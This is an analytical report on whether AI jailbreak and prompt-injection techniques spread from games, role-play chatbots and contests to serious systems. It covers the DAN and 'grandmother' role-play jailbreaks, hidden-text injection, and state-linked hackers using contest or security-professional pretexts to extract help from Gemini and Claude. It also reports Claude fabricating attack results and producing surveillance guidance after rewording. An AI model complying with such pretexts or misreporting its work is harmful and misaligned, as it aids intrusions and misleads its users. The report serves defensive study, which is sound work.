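# Games, Role-Play and Public Challenges as a Source of AI Misuse Techniques

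## Low-stakes AI products and how a misuse technique can spread from them

Since chatbots became widely available in late 2022, many people have tried to make them break their own rules. A good number do it for fun, in video games with talking characters, role-play chats and contests with prizes. Criminals and spies try to get past the same rules, sometimes in similar ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers linked to China who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer system they had already broken into. When Gemini refused, they posed as players in a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), a legal hacking competition in which players break into practice systems to find hidden strings, and Gemini gave them useful help. According to another Google account of the case, they kept up the contest story for several weeks.

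One claim about such cases is that techniques for misusing AI tend to appear first in low-stakes deployments, such as game characters or role-play chatbots, whose failure seems to harm no one seriously. On this view, the techniques then spread to consequential systems, whose failure can cost money, expose private data, aid a crime or injure people. If that is right, AI companies and regulators could get some warning by watching the games. The rival claim is that games only reveal weaknesses that attackers would find anyway. The contest story fits both claims. Real CTF players have every reason to ask a chatbot such questions, but a hacker who has just been refused could easily think of calling the request practice without ever having played. The question has become more pressing because, by May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift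 among attackers from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) provides the best early evidence about the people who do this for fun. It is based on interviews with 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They included senior scientists, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They talked mostly of curiosity and fun, with some worry about what the models could do, and they shared their findings on Twitter, Reddit and Discord. The study lists 35 techniques and describes the activity as non-malicious. That description is slightly less reliable because the researchers recruited people who were already posting in public, and someone planning a fraud would have had no reason to post.

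### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

Developers put guardrails on large language models: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, standing instructions that it receives before each conversation, and filters on its input and output. When Epic Games put an AI Darth Vader into its game Fortnite in May 2025, the guardrails ruled out romantic talk and politics, among many other things. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reported that players were testing the guardrails on the first day. Vader swore at one player, and Epic issued a fix.

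Getting Vader to swear is a mild jailbreak, meaning user input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term similarly. A count of jailbreaks therefore depends partly on who decides what the model should have refused. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for all its customers to comply. According to statements that the programmer Willison (2026) collected on his blog, the model had refused when testers asked it to review some code for security problems. They then asked it just to repair the code and, with further manual work, turned the result into scripts that tested the repairs. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report, said the model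 was working as intended.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text in. For example, a visitor might get a shoe shop's chatbot to write a limerick by telling it to forget about shoes. Indirect prompt injection hides the text in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives the harmless example of white text on a white page that asks any AI reading it to reply only in emoji. The same trick could get a weak job applicant an interview if a recruiter's AI obeys a line hidden in the applicant's CV.

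People on forums often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, as Rossi and colleagues also observed. The difference affects how easily a technique can spread from a game to other products. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of an indirect injection. Most players type their tricks directly to the model, so a trick that began in a game has to be placed in content the model reads for someone else before it can harm that person, and it may not work there.

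Injection becomes more dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions through tools such as a browser or a payment system. A harmless agent might be a castle guard in a game. Epic Games (2026), explaining its tools for building AI characters in Fortnite, gives the example of a system that opens the city gates if the player succeeds. An agent that reads email and sends money has the same general design, but an injection against it could do much more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls injections against agents particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

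Researchers usually report such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a hundred players ask Vader to sing and twelve get a song, the rate is 12%. Rates from different tests are seldom comparable because they depend on the attack, the target and what counts as success. They can still be high on recent models. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested models in control of robot arms, measured rates between 82% and 91% for indirect injection. A measured rate can also be too low if testers read only the agent's final answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks against agents, warns that this answer may be safe while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remains compromised.

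### Why one model can fail alike in a game and in a bank

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied Darth Vader's lines in a video game and also sorted customers' requests at the American bank Wells Fargo. Such sharing is common because few companies train their own large models. A game studio and a bank may well rent the same one, and both inherit any weaknesses that the model's maker failed to train away.

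A product that inherits a model's weakness doesn't necessarily inherit the same potential for harm. VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions* reports that when customers use the bank's assistant, Fargo, the bank's own software removes personal details before anything reaches Google's model. The model then works out what the customer wants, such as a savings balance, and the bank's systems do the rest. Someone who fooled the model could make it misread a request but could not make it reveal an account number, because it never receives one. Scale still raises the stakes. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant* reported that Fargo had helped customers with more than a billion transactions by March 2026.

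The weakness is older than language models. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that the fix was to send control signals down a separate channel, and counts prompt injection among the many attacks that pass off data as commands. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by forcing the database to treat the form's contents only as data. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it only predicts the next piece of text from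 all the text so far, and David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed.

Developers try to draw a boundary between sources of text. Their software labels each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user, the model's own earlier reasoning, or a tool such as a browser, whose output should carry no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those labels have much effect inside the model. They trained a simple detector to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. The training passages were identical apart from the label, so the detector could learn only from the label. They then took text that real users had written and labelled it as tool output. Across four models, the detector still put the probability that it was user text at 76% to 88%.

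The models identified the speaker by the style of the text, and the label had little effect. The researchers call this role confusion, and its degree predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away a secret file, the success rate was 2% where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

The four models were mid-sized, and the finding may not hold for the largest ones. An attack the same researchers based on the finding succeeded about 60% of the time against leading models of late 2025. In a plain-language account of the work, Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack. But the researchers suspect these models have learned to reject a style of writing and still can't identify where a text came from.

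Role confusion concerns who is speaking, so it does not explain why a model drops its rules inside a story. For role-play, NIST points to a conflict between a model's training to refuse and its readiness to follow the user and take on a part. Both faults are in the model, which the game and the bank both use.

### Five routes of transfer

A technique transfers when somebody uses it in a second setting, whether word for word or only in its idea. The most direct route is between products that share a model, as with Vader and Fargo, because a weakness that a player finds in the game is already present in the bank's product. Techniques can also transfer between products with different models, because some attacks are what NIST calls transferable, meaning that they work on models other than the one they were found on.

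People also spread prompts by copying them. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, notes that people often publish the prompts that work. Rossi and colleagues describe a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks and rated their quality, and a Reddit community that traded them. People on hobbyist forums spread role-play jailbreaks this way. Copying is the easiest route to prove, because the words match, and also the easiest to close. When Rossi and colleagues tested the prompts they had collected, some needed reworking and others no longer worked because developers had patched against them.

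A copied idea lasts longer than copied wording. The attackers who posed as CTF players needed only the idea that a model will treat a hacking question differently if it is part of a game. Filters that look for known phrases do little against this because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Refusing every hacking question framed as part of a game would hurt real players, and Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that the same questions would be harmless coming from them. It is also very hard to show that anybody copied an idea, because there is no distinctive text to trace.

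Sometimes people and infrastructure move from low-stakes uses to more serious ones. A person who steals cloud credentials to run an unfiltered romance chatbot at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking, has access that a more serious criminal could use or buy. State hackers seem to use stolen access too. A Russian government group used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and the malware had a publicly hosted model write its commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks it probably did so with stolen access tokens. Nothing connects those tokens to role-play, so the case shows only that there is demand for stolen access. People can also bring techniques to defence. According to Inie and colleagues, a few prolific jailbreakers built collections of techniques that model developers consulted.

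Finally, some organisers collect attacks on purpose. A prompt-attack game or prize contest can record every attempt, and whoever holds the records can use them to train a defence or study them to develop an attack. Ye and colleagues first developed their attack for a contest that OpenAI ran in late 2025, which they won, and worked out the general theory behind it only afterwards. Contest data is biased, however, because contestants are given goals that differ from those of a real attacker, such as a thief. In HackAPrompt, an early worldwide competition, the goal was nearly always to make the model print one fixed taunt, and Inie and colleagues wonder how far that goal shaped the methods people tried.

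### Four tests for each case

Resemblance between a game trick and a crime proves little by itself. Four questions help to separate real transfer from coincidence.

1. Did the low-stakes use come first? Dates of publication are a poor guide to this, because people who mean harm don't publish and careful researchers often wait.
2. Is there a traceable route? Matching text, a shared account or a suspect's own statement would do. A similar idea appearing some months later would not.
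3. Did the technique work on arrival? A model's forbidden answer is one thing and a loss to somebody is another. In the CTF case Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system, but Google's account does not say that the attackers got any further because of it.
4. Would attackers have found it anyway?

The last question is the hardest because it concerns a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Research on how often two parties independently find the same flaw in ordinary software offers a rough comparison. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a rate of 12.7% for its whole dataset, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for recent Android flaws. A RAND study of stockpiled secret flaws, reported by CyberScoop, found less overlap, with outsiders having discovered about 5.7% of the flaws after one year and 40% after fourteen years. If jailbreaks were rediscovered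 at similar rates, attackers would not know most of what players find until somebody told them, and the rival claim would look weak.

Prompt attacks probably don't behave like that, because finding a flaw in Chrome takes rare skill, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can attack a chatbot. It seems that prompt injection was discovered at least twice within months. Rossi and colleagues recount that researchers at the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and that September Riley Goodside demonstrated it on Twitter, presumably without having seen the report. NIST also describes automated set-ups in which one model writes jailbreaks, a second receives them and a third judges the results, with no human needed to refine the attempts. This favours the rival claim, at least for simple tricks.

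Seeing a technique in a low-stakes product can still give a company early warning, even if attackers would have found it anyway. Suppose fraudsters would have found a trick on their own six months after players did. A company that had watched the players would have had those six months to prepare, even though the players didn't cause the fraud. The time between a technique's first appearance in a low-stakes setting and its first harmful use elsewhere is its lead time. For early warning, the order of events matters more than whether attackers learned the technique from players. The warning is worthless if attackers found the technique first, or if false alarms are so common that nobody acts on the true ones.

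## Role-play jailbreaks shared by hobbyists

About two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people on Reddit were sharing a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who would answer questions that ChatGPT refused. DAN was a role-play jailbreak, which asks the model to play a character or continue a fiction in which its rules do not apply. Over the following year, hobbyists openly posted hundreds more jailbreaks, with dates and usernames. This let researchers trace the texts from one forum to the next, which is rarely possible with misuse techniques.

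### "Do Anything Now"

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced the DAN character to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name. He had been reading a Reddit forum where people swapped ways of getting ChatGPT to play parts, such as a computer terminal or a "mean girl" with views on Israel and the Palestinians. In December 2022 he posted a prompt that told ChatGPT to play someone free of the usual limits on AI. The prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing, according to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to 15 December 2022 but credits a different Reddit user, so the author is less certain than the month.

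Many of DAN's answers were silly. It blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's death and predicted that AI would surpass human understanding at 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045. Other answers were nastier, such as its remarks about the "context" of Hitler's atrocities.

Within days the prompt stopped working for some people. They suspected that OpenAI was blocking it, but OpenAI declined to comment. Other Reddit users reworded it until it worked again and numbered their versions like software. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a scoring game in which the model lost points whenever it dropped the character and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users had no power to carry out the threat, but many reported that it worked.

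Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, later compared four versions of DAN, making 200 attempts with each. DAN 5.0 got a prohibited answer 93 times, and versions 7.0, 8.6 and 9.0 did so 196, 197 and 200 times. The real gap was wider, because a quarter of the attempts concerned political campaigning and government decisions, where ChatGPT answered everything, so even a useless prompt would have scored about 50. Liu and colleagues think the older version did worse because OpenAI had learnt to recognise it. The hobbyists were keeping up easily, as DAN 9.0 came out only about a month after DAN 5.0.

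### A grandmother on Discord

In March 2023 the chat service Discord announced Clyde, a chatbot that answered questions and played games. AI Business' *Discord Gets a ChatGPT-Style Chatbot Named Clyde* reported that it used OpenAI's technology. Discord switched it off on 1 December 2023, according to Stealth Optional's *Discord AI Clyde is going offline in December*.

In April 2023 a user asked Clyde, Discord's AI chatbot, to play a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her job making napalm. Clyde stayed in character and listed ingredients. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* reported the exchange from a post by Annie, who ran a server on the social network Mastodon. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 19 April 2023. Annie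 may have posted slightly earlier, but it can't have been much earlier because Clyde was only weeks old.

Users tried the idea on ChatGPT almost at once. Gizmodo Australia reproduced a tweet, also from 19 April, by a user who at first could not get the grandmother prompt to work there. He succeeded after adding another layer of fiction, making the grandmother a character in a film script. Another user had asked Clyde for a cartoon episode about napalm. Clyde refused until the user promised that the characters would discourage viewers from making it.

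This example shows that a jailbreak's idea can transfer even when its wording changes. The idea began in a low-stakes deployment, and somebody successfully adapted it for a more widely used product. Both products ran on OpenAI's models, which must have helped. Prompts may also have moved in the other direction. *Google Is Making Drastic Moves*, from the newsletter Inclined, reported that someone got Clyde to discuss a drug recipe with the DAN prompt, which hobbyists had written for ChatGPT.

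The OECD entry classes the grandmother jailbreak as an incident in which harm had already occurred, because dangerous knowledge had spread. The AI that wrote this assessment also acknowledged that people would be hurt only if someone used the information maliciously. Kotaku's writer found the case hard not to laugh at and mentions nobody who used the information that way.

### A character to whom the rules do not apply

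The DAN prompt says that the rules are gone, whereas the grandmother request relies on a sentimental story and never mentions rules. In both cases, the user still wants the same forbidden answer but has changed the setting so that a refusal would spoil the scene. This fits NIST's explanation that a model's readiness to play a part can conflict with its training to refuse.

Liu and colleagues call this method pretending. They distinguish it from attention shifting, in which the user gives the model a different task, such as translating a text or predicting a program's output, that produces the forbidden answer as a by-product. They also describe privilege escalation, in which the user claims to have switched on an unrestricted mode. To see how common each was, they examined 78 jailbreaks posted by late April 2023 on Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on which prompts worked. Three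 researchers sorted the prompts separately and then settled their disagreements.

Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, or 97%. Privilege escalation appeared in 14 and attention shifting in five, usually combined with pretending. Pretending is a broad category that includes posing as a scientist running an experiment, but Liu and colleagues' attempt counts for each pattern imply that 70 of the prompts asked the model to play a character.

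They think pretending is popular because it is easy. A translation trick requires two languages and a fake special mode requires some knowledge of computers, but anyone can make up a character. Pretending was also effective. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered none of 25 plain questions about illegal activities but gave prohibited answers in 70% of 1,950 attempts that used the jailbreaks. The 97% figure, however, describes only the jailbreaks people chose to publish on one website.

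Role-play jailbreaks continued after DAN. GZERO Media reported that a hacker known as Amadon later got information about making explosives from ChatGPT by telling it that they were playing a game in a fantasy world where its usual guidelines did not apply. The hacking-contest pretext that state-linked hackers used on Gemini is less fanciful but similar, because it also presents a harmful request as part of a game.

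Companies can't simply block role-play jailbreaks, because innocent people make very similar requests. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mapped prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests about games, players and stories. Many of those ordinary requests also asked ChatGPT to play a character.

### How the prompts travelled in 2023

Shen and colleagues made the largest early study of how jailbreaks spread. They gathered 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels that users had attached. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost completely on which were jailbreaks.

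The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 posted just one. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active user shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To find out which prompts descended from which, the researchers counted the character changes needed to turn one prompt into another. They linked similar prompts and used an algorithm to sort them into 131 "communities". The word is misleading, since each is a family of similar texts whose writers may never have spoken to one another. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, with only two accounts posting them. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and reached seven sources.

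Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord, and websites that collected them followed an average of 23 days later. This delay measures how long hobbyists took to copy from other hobbyists. It does not measure lead time, which runs until the first harmful use, because Shen and colleagues recorded no harmful uses.

The number is rough even as a measure of copying. Shen and colleagues first saw a DAN prompt on 8 January 2023, but people had been posting it since mid-December on another Reddit forum, where the study's earliest jailbreaks date from February. They missed the start of the most famous jailbreak by more than three weeks, as long as the lag they were trying to measure. The usual route also changed during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT. The researchers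 think people had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a service there and used the forums to promote it.

The "Anarchy" family of prompts, which pushed models towards unethical answers, spread far more slowly. It appeared on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that the slow spread was deliberate, because users asked one another not to repost the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A company that watched only public pages would have learnt of Anarchy more than three months after it appeared.

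Shen and colleagues then tested the jailbreaks by combining five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules covered, such as fraud and malware. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests per model. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when asked plainly, 69% with the average jailbreak and nearly 100% with the best one. The average jailbreak had a larger effect on questions about illegal activities, raising the share answered from 5% to 52%.

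These prompts also worked on models they were not written for. The best ones succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. A third model, Dolly, reached 94% with the best jailbreak, but it had answered 86% of the questions without any, so its result is much weaker evidence that the prompts work.

The evidence for transfer between forums is strong. The order of events is roughly known, the matching text makes the route traceable, and the prompts worked on several companies' chat models. But the researchers counted a prompt as successful when a model answered a question that GPT-4 had written for the experiment. Nobody lost money or private data, and the researchers tested no bank's assistant and no agent. They mention that sellers of criminal AI services were using jailbreaks by then, which makes a link to the forums plausible. However, they don't trace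 any of those services' prompts back to a hobbyist's post, and the sellers could have written their own in an afternoon, as Walker did.

### Play, curiosity and malice

The people who wrote the famous prompts mostly describe the work as play. The creator of DAN 5.0 told Getahun that it was a fun task, done partly to see how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, also spoke of a "fun side". He agreed that OpenAI should restrict its model but thought it had gone too far. Walker said that other users were making evil versions of ChatGPT and that he wanted a neutral one.

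In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who founded Jailbreak Chat, similarly said that getting a forbidden answer felt like reaching the next level of a game. Some of the answers people wanted posed little danger. Albert used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Hemingway, and Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament, though the prediction was wrong.

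People interviewed by Inie and colleagues also described being motivated by curiosity and fun. One participant challenged friends and family to get a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Others wanted attention online, and one hoped someone would hire him for his jailbreaks. Several worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public.

Inie and colleagues interviewed only people who posted openly, and they admit that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them, so their findings don't show that malice was rare. Shen and colleagues overstate malice by calling accounts "adversarial", and sometimes "malicious", merely for posting a jailbreak, which would include someone who wanted better imitations of Hemingway. The secrecy around Anarchy is also ambiguous, because a hobbyist who wants a prompt to keep working has as much reason to hide it from OpenAI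 as a criminal does.

The author's motive is a poor guide to how other people will use a prompt. Most of the popular jailbreaks were templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) separates such a prompt into an exploit, which gets past the model's training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. The jailbreak's author publishes the exploit with a blank space, and each user fills in a payload. Walker could be sincere about his neutral intentions without knowing what people who copied DAN would ask for.

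The hobbyists' influence is best documented in research and defence. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers who study attacks on models commonly said they took up the subject because they had seen users get round safeguards and share the conversations online. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreaks in early 2023 and wrote that "democratized red teaming", meaning attack-testing by the public, was one reason for releasing models. Researchers and executives talk about where they get their ideas and fraudsters usually don't, so defenders may not have learnt more from the hobbyists than criminals did.

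### Personas on the models of 2025 and 2026

The jailbreak prompts of 2023 became much less effective, starting that same year. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average jailbreak succeeded 69% of the time on the March version, 67% on the June version and only 10% on the November version. Asking directly still got an answer 42% of the time on the November version, so adding the average jailbreak now made an answer less likely.

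OpenAI seems to have blocked the wording of the old prompts, but the idea behind them still worked. The November version refused many of these prompts even when the only question was what one plus one makes. When the researchers introduced typing errors into 10% of the words, the success rate of the best jailbreak rose from 48% to 86%.

Later models resist the DAN persona better. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested the original kind of DAN prompt on six old and new models. They made five attempts at each of 100 harmful goals with the prompt, and the same number with plain requests.

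| Model | Goals achieved with plain requests | Goals achieved with DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 95% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% |

On the two most advanced models, asking directly worked better than using the persona prompt. Two other persona prompts from the same period, one of them a fake developer mode, never worked on either model. Luo and Han suspect that developers now train their models against these fixed characters, and dropped persona prompts from the rest of their study.

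Other attacks held up much better. The most successful ones disguised the request as a different task, similar to the attention shifting that Liu and colleagues had found in only five of 78 prompts. The best of these achieved 98% of the goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. It was allowed 36 attempts at each goal and DAN only five, but plain requests with 36 attempts achieved only 8% and 6% of the goals on the same two models. A company that ranked threats in 2023 by their popularity on Jailbreak Chat would have put personas first and disguised tasks near the bottom, and after a few months that ranking would have been wrong for years.

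Role-play persists because people now combine it with other techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of conversational attacks, found that role-play was the most common technique in combined attacks, appearing 331 times. DAN-style combinations succeeded 31.8% of the time, after the researchers excluded one unusually easy task. That is far above the figures that Luo and Han report for GPT-4o and Claude. Some of the goals were milder, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word. Someone in a conversation may also be able to adjust a character as they go, which a fixed prompt does not allow.

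Jailbreaks of all kinds are generally becoming less successful. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 methods on 12 models in the GPT and Llama families and found that success rates fell in newer models. It also found that small models sometimes resisted better than large ones, but only because they could not follow a complicated prompt well enough to produce anything harmful. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking requests, its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests are not limited to role-play, so they don't show how well a new persona would work against Astra.

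Copying a prompt from one product to another has become unreliable too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on 12 models and found that only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Reliable prompts carried over more often between models developed from the same base model. A jailbreak that players find in a game is therefore a more urgent warning for companies whose products use the same base model as the game.

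## State-linked hackers, public jailbreaks and the hacking-contest pretext

Government-backed hackers have also tried using jailbreaks copied from the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), which covers how such hackers used Gemini during 2024, describes a few of these attempts, which failed. In November 2025, the group described China-linked attackers who got further by saying they were in a hacking contest. It is much harder to tell where they got that technique.

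### Public jailbreaks pasted into Gemini

According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google found state-backed groups from more than 20 countries misusing its chatbot. Most used it to work faster, asking for research, help with code and text for phishing emails, and they usually didn't try jailbreaks.

Computer Weekly reported that Google saw only a "handful" of attempts to get around Gemini's guardrails with publicly known jailbreaks, and considered them low-effort. Some of the users wanted basic instructions for making malware. Fortune (2025) described one group that tried several public jailbreaks to get attack code in Python. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* reported that the attempts failed and Gemini gave its standard safety responses.

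This fits the decline that Shen and colleagues measured in old public prompts during 2023. Google can also find the prompts that hackers find on websites.

Google could recognise these failed jailbreaks because they were public, which also made them easy to train against. A hacker who reworded a prompt or wrote a new one might have succeeded without Google noticing a jailbreak at all. The finding is good evidence that copying well-known wording was a poor method by 2024, but little can be inferred from it about how often state-linked hackers got past Gemini by other means.

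### Why a contest is a good excuse

In a typical capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, organisers publish a list of separate challenges, and players earn points by submitting hidden strings called flags. In most contests, players attack websites, programs or encrypted files that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a ten-day contest in which players had to break AI models instead. It had 11 challenges, and 504 people registered, of whom 217 played.

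A player in a hacking contest who asks a chatbot how to get into a server has the owner's permission to break in. If she succeeds, she gets some points and nobody loses anything. An attacker trying to break into a company's network can ask the same question, and nothing in it shows that the company hasn't given permission.

The China-linked attackers exploited this ambiguity repeatedly. They were already using Gemini to write bait messages, set up infrastructure and build tools for extracting stolen data. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that after the contest story got them a helpful answer to a request Gemini had refused, they added it to many other requests about phishing, breaking into particular programs and email services, and writing web shells, which are small programs left on a server to control it remotely. Sometimes they embellished the story by asking about something a member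 of another team had supposedly said.

A person reading the whole exchange might have become suspicious, because the attackers asked about a system they had already broken into and mentioned a contest only after Gemini refused. Phishing is also an odd request when the targets are practice machines. A filter that checks each message separately would miss the change of story and might well miss the odd request too.

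Google says Gemini also produced safety responses during this activity, so the contest story did not work every time, but Google does not give a success rate.

An Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros used academic pretexts instead of a hacking contest. When Gemini refused to help with its malware, the group claimed to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. It then mistakenly revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key in a script it asked Gemini to help with, and Google used these to disrupt its campaign.

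### Posing as a professional

The pretext with the most serious known results had nothing to do with games. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

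The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic considers the false identity the key to the deception, but the operators used both methods together, so its account can't show how well the false identity would have worked alone.

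Anthropic rightly calls this role-play, but here the humans played the part, whereas DAN's users asked the model to become someone else. Claude remained an assistant helping people who seemed entitled to its help. The contest story works the same way. A model trained to recognise fictional characters would not necessarily detect either pretext, because neither contains a fictional character.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking Anthropic's account. SC Media noted within a day of publication that disclosures of state espionage typically involve government agencies, statements from victims and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic says it informed the authorities and affected organisations, but it names no victims. Anthropic does report faults in its own product. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't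 work, so the operators had to check everything.

Hackers continued to pose as professionals in 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had posed to Gemini as a security researcher trying out a hacking tool, then directed the model to analyse possible ways into specific American targets. By May, the same Google team reported that attackers "often" used the persona of a security expert. One group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for weaknesses in the software of internet routers. This is slightly closer to DAN because the model is given a role, but the role is an ordinary job and the prompt doesn't claim that the rules are gone.

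Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Its case studies of hacking and influence operations mention no contest or game as a pretext. Several users in China did ask Claude to play an analyst working for the Chinese state, but this role did little to disguise their requests. In one case linked to the Chinese police, Claude refused to produce a report about suppressing unrest. The user tried again with different prompts and got guidance that named ten private citizens to be controlled.

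### Contest labels in the attacks of 2026

Attackers still seem to use the contest pretext. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks that the security company Sysdig observed from ten internet addresses. The attacks exploited known flaws in several programs, many of them used to run AI systems. Much of the traffic was labelled as part of a capture-the-flag contest or a hunt for software flaws. Similar labels appeared in passwords and in the names that attackers gave to access keys, where a human would rarely bother to put them.

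Clark never saw the prompts, but he infers from what the attackers left behind that they had told an AI model they needed code for a contest, and that the model named things accordingly. This is plausible, since coding models tend to name things after words in the request. But the attackers could also have added the labels on purpose, since Clark mentions that the labels misled AI tools used to analyse the traffic into treating it as harmless.

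Clark also infers that several attackers came up with the contest story independently, but the ten addresses don't establish that. Two sets of attacks that Sysdig tracks separately used exactly the same labels against several different programs. Clark considers collaboration or a shared tool possible, but thinks it more likely that two people separately gave a model the same excuse. Two separate conversations would be unlikely to produce the same made-up labels repeatedly, so a shared tool seems more likely for that pair. The differently worded labels from other addresses are better evidence for his inference.

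Another attack in Clark's article is a clearer example of copying, in this case from professional security work. A published warning about a flaw in an AI agent included a harmless demonstration, in which a request worded like an official security test made the agent create a file. An attacker kept the official-sounding wording but replaced the harmless instruction with one that would hand over control of the machine. The demonstration came first, and the matching text shows that the attacker copied it. A company would have needed to read security advisories, rather than watch gamers, to get advance notice of this attack.

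These reports don't show how common contest pretexts are. Google uses "often" to describe expert personas and gives no number, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical of misuse. A successful pretext is also easy to miss, because the conversation looks like one with a student or a security tester. In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to frameworks that run several agents. An attacker could put one false story in the agents' standing instructions and reuse it for thousands of tasks, so counting the people who tell the story would become less informative.

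### Did the pretext come from players?

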